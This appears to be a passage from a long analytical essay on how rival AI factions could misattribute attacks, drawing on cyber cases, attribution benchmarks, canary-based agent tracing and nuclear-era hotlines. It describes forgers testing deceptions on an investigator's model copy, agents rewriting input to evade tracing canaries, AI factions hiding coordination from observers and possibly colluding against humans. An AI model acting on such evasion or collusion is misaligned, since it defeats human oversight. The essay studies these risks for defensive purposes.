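China's response to the Volt Typhoon accusations shows how such a plea can work. American officials blame hackers working for China, known as Volt Typhoon, for years of intrusions at US ports, water utilities and airports. *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), a report by China's national computer virus centre (CVERC), calls the story an American false flag. Part of its evidence is Marble, a leaked American toolkit for disguising the origins of code. A test file in Marble contains text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian and Arabic, which CVERC takes as a sign that the toolkit was built to frame other countries.

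Marble may show that American agencies could plant false clues, although its foreign-language text might only have been there to test whether the tool could scramble it. Neither reading connects Marble to the Volt Typhoon intrusions. The German think tank DGAP says that an earlier CVERC report, which blamed a criminal gang, misrepresented the work of two security companies. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* reported that one of them, Trellix, objected publicly.

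*China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in December 2024. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit admission and a warning. The remarks were ambiguous, and the accounts come from anonymous sources. But if the Americans understood correctly, China was denying the attacks in public while using them as a threat in private. Claiming to have been framed can therefore be useful even if the victim never believes it, because it gives everyone else a reason to doubt the accusation.

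The plea most weakens evidence that is easy to forge. In the earlier example, B was 49 percent likely to be guilty given traces of its tools. If A expects more provocations, and so raises its prior for C from 5 to 15 percent and lowers its prior for an accident to 50 percent, the probability of B's guilt falls to 29 percent. If A also finds the secret keys that only B should hold, the same change in priors lowers that probability much less, from 93 to 81 percent. A would still retaliate if its threshold were 60 percent.

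B could go further and leave clumsy traces of its own tools, so that its real attack looked like a bad forgery. Kaspersky's analysts were right to distrust the Lazarus header, but if a faction distrusted every close match, B could escape blame by leaving obvious evidence against itself.

General suspicion can also make it harder for allies to act together. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, a US counter-intelligence official predicted that AI-made deceptions would make every source of information increasingly suspect. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in the same article that this loss of confidence would make it harder to unite people against an attack. Both statements are predictions. But if A needed help from other factions to deter B, it would have to convince them, as well as itself,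 that the evidence against B was real. One exposed frame-up could make that harder for years, because every guilty faction afterwards could cite it and claim to have been framed too.

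## Would more capable AI systems be harder to mislead?

If A were a better investigator, a guilty B would find it harder to pass off its attack as a frame-up, and C would find it harder to frame an innocent B. Progress in AI should improve A's investigations. But it should also make B better at hiding and C better at forgery, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

### How AI could help each side

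Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to make attribution easier in some ways and harder in others, and leaves open which effect will matter more. An AI investigator could compare more evidence, from more complicated sources, than a team of people can. Even if an AI system carried out a whole attack, some clues would remain, such as the attacker's motive, the ownership of the servers and the messages between the attacker's leaders.

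AI could also shorten investigations, which can take months or years, but faster analysis would not remove legal restrictions like those that slowed the Solar Sunrise investigators in 1998. Attacks are getting faster too. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a campaign, probably built with the help of language models, in which an intruder went from initial access to administrator control of a network within minutes.

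Lohn is pessimistic partly because automated attacks leave fewer human traces and attackers who share a model leave similar code. An attacker could also tell a model to imitate another group. Kaspersky exposed the forgery in the malware used against the 2018 Olympics because the copied header did not match the rest of the program. An AI forger could look for such mismatches before releasing the malware, just as an AI investigator could look for them afterwards.

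Principal attribution could suffer even more. Lohn suggests that attackers could place agents around the world with few features linking them to whoever made or deployed them. Attackers could also hijack other people's agents with hidden instructions.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, raise the possibility that confident attribution becomes impossible. They start from the premise that deterrence works only on attackers who think they might get caught. A nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay anonymous, because satellites detect missile launches and forensic scientists can analyse nuclear material. AI might help create weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that take a long time to show symptoms. It might also produce enough disinformation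 to hide the culprit. They present this as one way deterrence could fail, not as a forecast, and they do not weigh it against how AI might help investigators.

A model might leave distinctive traces, such as a particular way of organising code. A could then work out which model an attacker had used. That alone would rarely identify the attacker, but it would be much stronger evidence if only B had the model. C would then have a good reason to imitate that model's traces.

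### What an automated attack left behind

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) describes what Google's analysts believe was the first cyberattack to run from start to finish without human direction. The attacking system, which the report calls exploit_agent, compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack on that flaw and launched it.

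According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the analysts also found that the AI attack tools now in use "trade stealth for velocity". The tools leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, but the analysts expect the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

The noisy traces are also more useful for detecting an attack than for identifying the attacker, because several groups use the same freely available tools. The FBI has warned that attackers have used one of them, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other targets since at least August 2026. A victim might recognise ARTEX at once without knowing who was running it.

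Most of what Google learned about exploit_agent's operator came from ordinary carelessness. The operator had left a server exposed, containing stolen data and attack scripts. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victims' data suggested an interest in French websites. Google did not name a group or state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

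Comments that anyone could have faked are weak evidence for a headline about "Russian-speaking hackers". Riley quotes one comment with an instruction for the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a note from an AI assistant to its user, so it may not have been written by a person, though the user probably read Russian.

The server also held a script for deleting other attackers' webshells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server. If one intruder removes another's tools, investigators may blame the one that remains for everything that happened on the machine.

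### How well models find the agent at fault

Researchers have tested AI investigators on a simpler problem, in which several AI agents fail at a shared task and a model must read the record and name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task, contains 184 records of failed runs, 58 designed by people and 126 produced automatically. The best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent, according to Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*.

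Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on part of the benchmark. The table shows three of the strongest and a small open-weight model, Gemma 4B. The short records average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short records | Right step, short records | Right agent, long records | Right step, long records |
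|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Gemma 4B | 27% | 8% | 61% | 7% |

Opus 5's score of 82 percent matches 23 correct answers out of 28, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 92 percent. Gemma named the right agent in most of the long records but almost never found the right step. A model can therefore blame the right agent without understanding what that agent did wrong.

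The difficulty comes mainly from having several agents and a long record. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs because models already score near the maximum on them. *CoLFA* (2026) reports that methods that read the whole record at once remain limited when the record is long and cluttered, while methods that search for suspicious steps and check them require more computation and gain little accuracy.

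A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the faulty step from this activity. With the small model Qwen 7B, a probe identified the right step in 48 percent of short records, compared with 14 percent for the best prompting method. They ran the probes only on small open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the strongest models have a similar gap.

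Some of the low scores are due to the test itself. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises benchmarks that allow only one correct answer, since experts can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure. Du and Chen had groups of agents solve maths problems and found that at least 95 percent of the failures they analysed were caused jointly, by one agent that made an error and another that failed to correct it when combining the answers. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original benchmark, makes the cause clearer. Each of its 12,326 failed runs was made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then inserting a fault. But in the cases that Reid and colleagues warn about, where the harm comes from many small actions, even a better investigator could only blame the whole group.

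The main weakness of these scores for A's purposes is that nobody was trying to mislead the investigator. The models were also assured that there was a mistake to find. Du and Chen removed that assurance by simulating accidents in a robot-run facility where no agent was at fault. The judge models blamed somebody in every run, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

In another test, a worker was injured because one party failed to send a stop command. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 percent of runs unless the instructions listed the silent party as a suspect. A would make a similar mistake if it never considered that C might have framed B. The judges were older open-weight models, so current models may do better. Still, the results show that an investigator can do fairly well on ordinary failures but very badly at recognising an accident.

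### When both sides improve

Suppose A becomes better at finding B's secret keys, which were the strongest evidence in the earlier example, and C becomes better at stealing and planting them. The table keeps the earlier figures for everything else, including the traces of B's tools.

| Situation | A finds the keys if B is guilty | A finds the keys if C framed B | Probability of B's guilt if A finds them |
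|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 5% | 93% |
| A improves, and the keys stay hard to steal | 80% | 8% | 93% |
| A improves, but the keys become easier to steal | 80% | 40% | 73% |
| A improves, but C can nearly always steal them | 80% | 80% | 57% |

A's confidence depends mainly on the ratio between the two middle columns. In each of the first two rows, A is ten times as likely to end up with the keys if B is guilty as if B was framed, so the keys are equally strong evidence against B. In the last row, the keys don't help A choose between B and C. They only rule out an accident or a lone human, and A's confidence falls below its retaliation threshold of 60 percent.

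A's improvement is still useful if the keys stay hard to steal. A finds them more often, and finding nothing is stronger evidence that B is innocent. If A finds nothing, the probability that B is guilty is 17 percent with the better search, down from 33 percent in the original example. So a more capable investigator can clear more innocent suspects even when its positive findings are no more reliable than before.

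In general, A should care less about its own skill than about which evidence remains hard to forge. AI makes clues that were already easy to fake even easier to fake. Records that match across separate organisations, like those in the Hugging Face case, should be harder to fake, and digital signatures may be the hardest. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, so cleverness does not help a forger who has neither the key nor a way to break the mathematics.

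Du and Chen tested the effect of signatures by adding forged messages to the records of simulated accidents. The forgeries caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials with unsigned records. When the records were signed, the forged messages failed the signature check and the verdict did not change.

Even signatures depend on problems that AI might solve. Generous and colleagues give code-breaking as an example of a task where AI can make huge numbers of attempts, because solutions are easy to check. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers, a problem some codes depend on, costs a few hundred dollars. Most attempts would fail, but an attacker needs only one that works. Using a stolen key to forge signatures would be simpler still.

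Time can favour the investigator, because C has to make its forgery convincing when it plants the evidence, while A can examine that evidence again a year later with a better model. But C needs the deception to last only until A strikes, so a faction that retaliates within minutes gives up this advantage.

### Could an innocent AI prove its innocence?

B might not want to wait for A's investigation. It could open its records to show that it never ordered the attack, or open its code to show that it would not have. Clifton suggests that copies of the two sides could inspect one another, which is one way to open the code.

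Du and Chen's system shows what opening the records might involve. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is responding to. At regular intervals, the system publishes a short mathematical fingerprint of everything recorded so far, which would no longer match the record if anyone later changed a message. After an accident, an auditor reruns the events without a suspicious message to see whether the harm would still have happened. The auditor finds an agent culpable only if it contributed to the harm and its own signed conduct broke a rule registered beforehand.

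This can protect an agent even from attackers who hold valid keys of their own. Such an attacker can wait for the victim's routine message and respond to it with a harmful command, so that the victim really is a cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks that used methods like this to draw in innocent agents. The audit never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker.

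Opening the records would work less well between rivals. The audit relies on the assumption that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination outside that channel, the audit still produced no false accusations, but it missed some of the responsibility. B's clean record could therefore mean that B is innocent or that it gave its orders elsewhere. A and B would also need to agree on the rules in advance. When Du and Chen changed the rules but not the facts, the verdict on culpability changed in about 70 percent of cases.

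If B opens its code to A, it could show a harmless version instead of the one that was running on the night of the fire. Lohn considers a related case, in which a defender captures an attacking agent and questions it or runs it in isolation to discover its intentions. This may work better for establishing what the agent was meant to do than for predicting what it will do next. If the attacker can update the agent, its current intentions reveal little about its later actions, and Lohn thinks defenders should assume that updating it is trivial.

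B also has reasons to refuse to open its code to A, even if A would believe what it saw. Opening the code could expose B's weak points. It could also show how B would respond to a provocation, a risk Lohn notes for captured agents. A could use that knowledge against B, and C could steal it from A.

But refusing is risky once A knows that B could have accepted. After finding traces of B's tools, A thought B was 49 percent likely to be guilty and held back. Suppose that a guilty B would always refuse an inspection and an innocent B would refuse half the time, to protect other secrets. If B refuses, the probability of its guilt rises to 66 percent, and A strikes. If an innocent B would refuse three-quarters of the time, the probability would rise only to 56 percent, and A would still hold back. A way to prove innocence can therefore endanger an innocent faction that has other secrets.

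### Investigators that share a model

A could ask a friendly faction, D, for a second opinion. Like the votes of A's own agents, that opinion is worth less if it comes from the same model as A's. Suppose A and D each fall for 20 percent of forgeries. A forgery will deceive both of them 4 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if their errors are identical.

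The danger grows if C can practise. With a copy of A's model, C could test ten different forgeries in private and use one that works. If each has a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The table shows the chance that C deceives both investigators.

| | C has one attempt | C tests ten forgeries on A's model first |
|---|---|---|
| D uses the same model as A | 20% | 89% |
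| D uses an unrelated model | 4% | 18% |

If A used an open-weight model, C could easily get a copy to practise on. This would be harder with a secret model, although C might learn something from a similar one.

The errors of real systems are probably neither completely independent nor identical. In *POIROT* (2026), the agents in a failed group vote privately on what went wrong. Their combined verdict was more accurate than a single model's in eight of nine combinations of test and model. Pooling helped even though the agents in each group apparently ran on the same model, perhaps because they had different roles in the task. But none of them faced a forger who had practised on that model.

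Du and Chen's simulated accidents show how a shared bias can persist through repeated questioning. They asked their judges to read the whole record at once, go through it step by step, or find the faulty part by repeatedly halving the record. With all three methods, the judges blamed somebody for every accident. If A had treated the three answers as separate opinions, it would have become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

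If A and B use similar models, C's forgery might even deceive B about its own conduct. If B could not vouch for all its agents, it might conclude from the planted evidence that one of them had burned the data centre, and A would take this as a confession. The same mistake might also lead B to offer compensation, which could keep the peace even though both were wrong about who was responsible.

The similarity could also help B correct A's mistake. If B knew from its own secure records that it was innocent, it could run its copy of the model on the planted evidence and see which detail had misled A. It could then suggest a test that A could carry out without trusting B. But B would need to see the evidence, and A might refuse to share it because, if B were guilty, it could learn what to hide next time.

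## What could keep a mistake or a provocation from starting a war?

A and B could agree on safeguards before any data centre burns. Some would help A identify the culprit or let B explain an accident quickly, and others would let A wait until it knew more. AI factions have never tried any of them, so the evidence comes from tests on today's agents and from relations between rival governments.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

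Tracing protects against blaming the wrong owner for what an agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes doing it with canaries, which are signals that an investigator plants where an agent will read them and that the company hosting the agent's model can later find in its logs. Suppose an unknown agent, posing as a customer, is probing A's support desk. The tracing has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force, writes canaries into the replies that the agent will read.
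2. The investigator notes when the agent read them, then sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each company that hosts AI models.
3. Each host searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A host that finds a match looks up the account. It can then warn the owner, suspend the account or pass the details to the investigator.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference code. When the test agents did not filter their input, the host found every code planted in a conversation or a server's response. But an attacker can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, which destroys an exact code, so the paper also tests canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page.

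Many callers are angry, so a single trait like anger doesn't identify anyone. The investigator secretly picks several traits from a long list, and the host reports a match if it finds enough of them in one session. The list for conversations had 30 traits, which allows 142,506 sets of five. For the results in the table, the investigator planted five traits, and the host had to find three of them in a conversation or four in either of the other two settings.

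| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the attacker knows the whole list of planted traits and changes every one it finds. This worked well in conversations, which are short. Planting more traits helps the host. In a test with nine traits, the host still found 85 percent of conversations after targeted rewriting.

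Evasion also makes the agent worse at its task, because the traits are part of the information it needs. In separate runs with six planted traits, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate on hacking challenges from 39 to 17 percent. But that agent ran on a small model, and a stronger one might rewrite its input with less loss. The detection rates for web pages and hacking challenges may also be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones.

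A match is only a lead, because unmarked conversations can also match. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were active in the time window, the settings in the table would produce about 150 false matches. Planting nine traits and requiring six for a match would reduce that to about 20, but the host would miss a fifth of the marked conversations.

The paper assumes that an attacker cannot make an honest host report a false match, but C might be able to do so. If C runs its own model, it could copy A's marked replies and immediately send them to one of B's agents. The host would then find the canaries in B's session. This attack is hypothetical, and A could guard against it by asking the host whether the matching session also produced the messages that A received.

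Tracing does not work against an attacker that runs its own model, or one whose host falsely reports finding nothing. An honest host would give A the same answer if B were innocent. It would also be too late to plant anything after the fire, but A could still ask hosts to search for a distinctive passage that the agent had already read.

Agents could also carry identifiers, much as cars carry number plates. An agent might show each service it uses a signed certificate naming its host and account. If OpenAI's agent had done this in June 2026, an Australian official who noticed it could have contacted the company that day. Identifiers are most useful after accidents, since an attacker would hide its own identifier or steal one of B's. Identifiers also let rivals see which services B's agents use. *Who Owns This Agent?* presents canaries partly as a way to avoid such constant disclosure.

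Signed logs would help later, when B has to account for what its agents did. Signatures defeated forged messages in Du and Chen's simulated accidents. A and B could also send each other a fingerprint of their logs every hour. The fingerprint would not reveal the entries, but if B later showed A its log, A could tell whether B had changed it since the fire.

B could still leave an action out of the log from the start. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) also note in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can hide their coordination in messages that look ordinary, so an observer who reads every message may still miss it. Even a complete and accurate log might therefore fail to reveal a plot among some of B's agents, and B might not know about the plot either.

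### Reporting an accident

A victim that knows whose system caused the harm can still mistake an accident for an attack. The rival can sometimes prevent this by explaining what happened before the victim has traced anything. An agreed practice that makes such mistakes less likely is called a confidence-building measure.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an early example on 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The agreement also covered unidentified objects detected by early warning systems and planned missile launches towards the other country, according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament. FAS's *Accidents Measures Agreement* adds that the two governments would use their hotline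 when they needed to clarify a situation quickly. The table adapts these duties to A and B.

| Duty in 1971 | Possible duty for A and B | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Report accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents | Report an escaped agent, even before knowing why it escaped | Taking an accident for an attack |
| Try to make the weapon involved harmless | Shut the agent down or tell the victim how to stop it | Taking continued harm for a campaign |
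| Report unidentified objects on warning systems | Ask the other side about suspicious activity | Acting on a false alarm |
| Announce missile launches towards the other side | Announce tests of hacking skills or large changes in power use | Taking a test for an attack |

The word "unexplained" meant that a government had to report an incident before it understood the cause. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI waited for a full account.

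The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) gave the United States and the Soviet Union each a permanent office for exchanging messages meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that people at both ends test the line every two hours. They argue that the centres have proved their worth but accept that their exact contribution is hard to measure. When no war happens, there is no evidence to show which safeguard prevented it.

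A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket from Norway and feared that it was an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat. B's notice would fail in the same way if it reached one of A's systems but not the one that decides on retaliation.

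### The new channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that the arrangement is best judged as a confidence-building measure. The arrangement does not limit what either country can build and has no means of enforcement or verification. But both countries worry about AI's effect on nuclear decisions, so each has a reason to make accidents easier to explain, even while they compete.

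By mid-November the governments had not publicly settled the details such a channel depends on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would require a warning or what should happen afterwards. Without a reporting threshold, each side could decide that its own embarrassing accident is too minor to mention.

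According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack.

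But governments have not always answered crisis calls. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided. Calls on a separate telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. In 2023, Chinese officials also refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman, a China specialist quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

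An AI faction might decide faster, but if it consisted of thousands of agents, it would still need one that could speak for all of them.

Elmgren and Koh, writing before the September agreement, recommend a voluntary channel that officials use routinely, so that it is working when they need it. It would carry only technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by outsiders, and leave out arguments over who was to blame. This might keep the channel open during a quarrel. But the channel would be least useful against a provocation, because if C framed B, A would regard the incident as a hostile act and B's denial as an argument over blame, which the channel excludes.

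### When silence looks like guilt

A channel can harm an innocent party that is slow to notice its own accidents. Suppose A finds one of B's agents in its network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. After an accident, B would report it within an hour 60 percent of the time, and the other 40 percent of the time B would not have noticed it yet. After an attack, B would falsely report an accident 20 percent of the time.

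| What A hears within an hour | Probability of an accident | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No channel exists | 50% | 50% |
| B reports an accident | 75% | 25% |
| B says nothing | 33% | 67% |

If A's retaliation threshold is 60 percent, A holds back when there is no channel but strikes if there is a channel and B stays silent. OpenAI took about a week to discover its own part in the Hugging Face attack, so it would have failed this test even though it meant no harm.

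A could reduce the danger by asking B before drawing conclusions from its silence. B could then say it was investigating, as Jiang's hotline would allow. A guilty B could say the same to gain time, so A would need to set a deadline and ask for something it could check, such as B's log for the hour in question.

The two sides might also investigate together. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks that would include consultation and review after an incident. Technical officials and industry representatives would take part. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

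Joint investigation would be most useful when each side holds half the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. A and B would probably not want to exchange all their records, but cryptographic methods can show which entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. B could still remove incriminating entries from its list before the comparison, though the hourly fingerprints would make that harder.

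### Could an outsider decide who was guilty?

If A doesn't believe B's account, both might accept a third party's. Most proposals for a third-party investigator concern cyberattacks by states. The best known is in *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a report that Microsoft commissioned from the American think tank RAND. It proposes a consortium of experts, with no governments as members, to investigate major attacks. In its summary of the report, the Internet Governance Project (2017) stresses that the consortium would draw its members from rival parts of the world, so that nobody could easily dismiss its findings as political.

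In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended an independent international mechanism to hold those who misuse cyberspace accountable, as the Stimson Center's *Advancing Accountability in Cyberspace* recounts. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) prefers a rule to a new institution, and would require any government that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to check the claim. Eichensehr criticises the United States, France, the Netherlands and Britain for blocking such standards.

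Governments have reasons to resist both ideas, since some of their best evidence comes from spies and intercepted messages. An AI faction might be just as unwilling to reveal how it detected an attack. Publishing the evidence would also show C what to include in its next forgery.

A case from outside cyberspace shows how politics can undermine a neutral judgement. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and in May the investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied responsibility and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China, North Korea's ally, never endorsed the finding. The foreign experts came from countries friendly to South Korea, so they did little to persuade the other side.

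The second case involved a body with a broader mandate. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and the investigation closed. No country has a veto in the OPCW, and in 2018 its members voted by a majority to let the organisation assign blame itself. A and B should therefore avoid giving either side the power to close their own investigative body after an unwelcome verdict.

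A verdict can be useful even if A does not fully trust the body that issues it. In the earlier crisis, A thought B was 67 percent likely to be guilty, above A's threshold of 60 percent. Suppose an honest body reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time, while a body that B secretly controls always clears B.

| Chance, in A's view, that B controls the body | Probability of B's guilt if the body clears B | A's response | Probability of B's guilt if the body blames B |
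|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | Holds back | 95% |
| 30% | 44% | Holds back | 95% |
| 50% | 54% | Holds back | 95% |
| 80% | 63% | Strikes | 95% |

If the body cleared B, A would hold back unless it thought B was at least 70 percent likely to control the body. A verdict against B is equally convincing in every row, because a body that B controlled would never blame B.

The last column also shows that if C fools the body, A becomes almost certain that an innocent B is guilty. Other factions may then support A's attack. C would have to deceive only the body instead of several separate investigators. The body would need investigators that do not share a model with one another or with A. It would also need to work quickly, but the *Cheonan* inquiry took almost two months.

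### Waiting before striking back

A would have more time for all of this if it could safely delay its response. Delay helps against every kind of misattribution because A does not need to know in advance which mistake it is making.

In the same crisis, A gains 2 if it strikes a guilty B and loses 3 if it strikes an innocent one. A could strike at once, or it could first search for B's secret keys, with the same chances of finding them as in the original example, and strike only if it found them.

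| A's choice | Expected gain | Chance of striking an innocent B |
|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 0 | 0% |
| Strike at once | 0.33 | 33% |
| Search, and strike only if it finds the keys | 0.63, less any damage from waiting | 1% |

Waiting is better as long as A expects a guilty B to do less than about 0.44 units of further damage during the search. If a second attack would do 2 units of damage, A should wait if a guilty B has less than a 22 percent chance of attacking again in that time. If spare equipment would reduce the damage to 0.4 units, A should wait even if a guilty B would certainly attack again.

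This is Schelling's argument about survivable weapons in another form. An AI faction might survive an attack by keeping copies of itself in several places, with separate power supplies and backups that an intruder cannot reach. A would then have less to fear from waiting. A could also tell B that it always waits, which would give B less reason to strike first after an accident.

But preparing to survive an attack can look like preparing to launch one. A faction planning a surprise attack would also copy itself to safe places, since it would expect retaliation. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team meant to show restraint, but the Chinese team mistook its actions for preparations for combat. One simulation cannot show how common such misreadings are, but it suggests that A should explain its precautions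 and take them in quiet times, when B has less reason to see them as a threat.

A can also respond with less than a full counterattack, such as by blocking traffic from B's machines, canceling shared passwords or stopping B's electricity supply for a week. Suppose A gains 1 from such a step if B is guilty and loses only 0.5 if B is innocent, because A can reverse the step and compensate B. A should then take the step if the probability that B is guilty is above 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 33 percent. At 49 percent, A should take the limited step, even though a full strike would be a mistake.

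After an investigation found that North Korea had sunk the warship *Cheonan*, South Korea cut off most trade with the North but did not attack. That avoided a war over the sinking, but in November 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Nobody can tell whether a harsher response would have prevented the shelling or started a larger conflict. Baliga and colleagues warn that a milder option can weaken deterrence if the defender uses it whenever it is unsure who attacked.

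A limited step also has to look limited to the other side. If A suddenly blocks B's traffic, B may think A is hiding preparations for an attack. If B's defences respond automatically, the exchange could escalate within seconds. A could lower that risk by announcing over the hotline what it was doing, when it would stop and what evidence would make it stop sooner.

### What would survive between misaligned AIs?

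Most of these proposals assume that people are in charge on both sides. If A and B pursued goals that no human had given them, they might still want to avoid a war that would use up resources on both sides. Elmgren and Koh think a channel is most secure when both governments believe they benefit from it, and the same reasoning applies to AI factions. A channel gives less protection if A expects to win easily or is looking for an excuse to fight.

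Tracing through hosts would probably be the first safeguard to fail, since powerful factions could run their own models. Signatures and log fingerprints would be more reliable because they don't depend on the other side's good character, although they do depend on secure keys and on what each side chooses to record. Delay and spare capacity need no cooperation from B, so they are the most dependable safeguards for A, as long as A wants to know who attacked it.

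The factions would also have to decide who runs the hotline. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies for the US-China channel, because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. AI factions may have no equivalent of a civilian agency. If people ran the line, they could hold back messages, and if another AI ran it, that AI might be C. A and B could instead connect directly, but then an intruder in either system might be able to use the line.

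Signatures would stop an operator from changing a message unnoticed, and numbering the messages would let the recipient notice if one was missing. Regular tests, like those at the nuclear centres, would show when somebody had cut the line. None of this would help if C stole B's signing key and sent a threat in B's name. A could guard against this by asking B to confirm the message through a second channel with a separate key. The hoax calls after the Mumbai attacks succeeded partly because Zardari's staff skipped this kind of check.

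People might not want A and B to understand each other too well. A communication line could help them clear up a false accusation and avoid a war that could destroy power stations and networks people need, but it could also help them plan a joint move against humans. Reading their messages might not be enough to detect such a plan, given the hidden coordination that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe.

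One compromise would be to allow only a few fixed messages, such as "one of our agents has escaped", "we are investigating" and "please check this address". With eight possible messages, each carries at most three bits of information. If the factions could choose freely among them every two hours, they could still exchange 1,080 bits in 30 days, enough for about 135 letters of ordinary text. They could pass more through the timing of messages or the addresses they mentioned. People could tighten the rules by fixing when messages are sent and checking that each report matches a real incident.

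Tighter rules would also make the channel less useful for preventing war. B could report an escaped agent but could not offer compensation or suggest a test of the evidence. People would have to choose how much the factions could say without knowing whether the next message would be an honest warning, a lie or part of a plan against humans.
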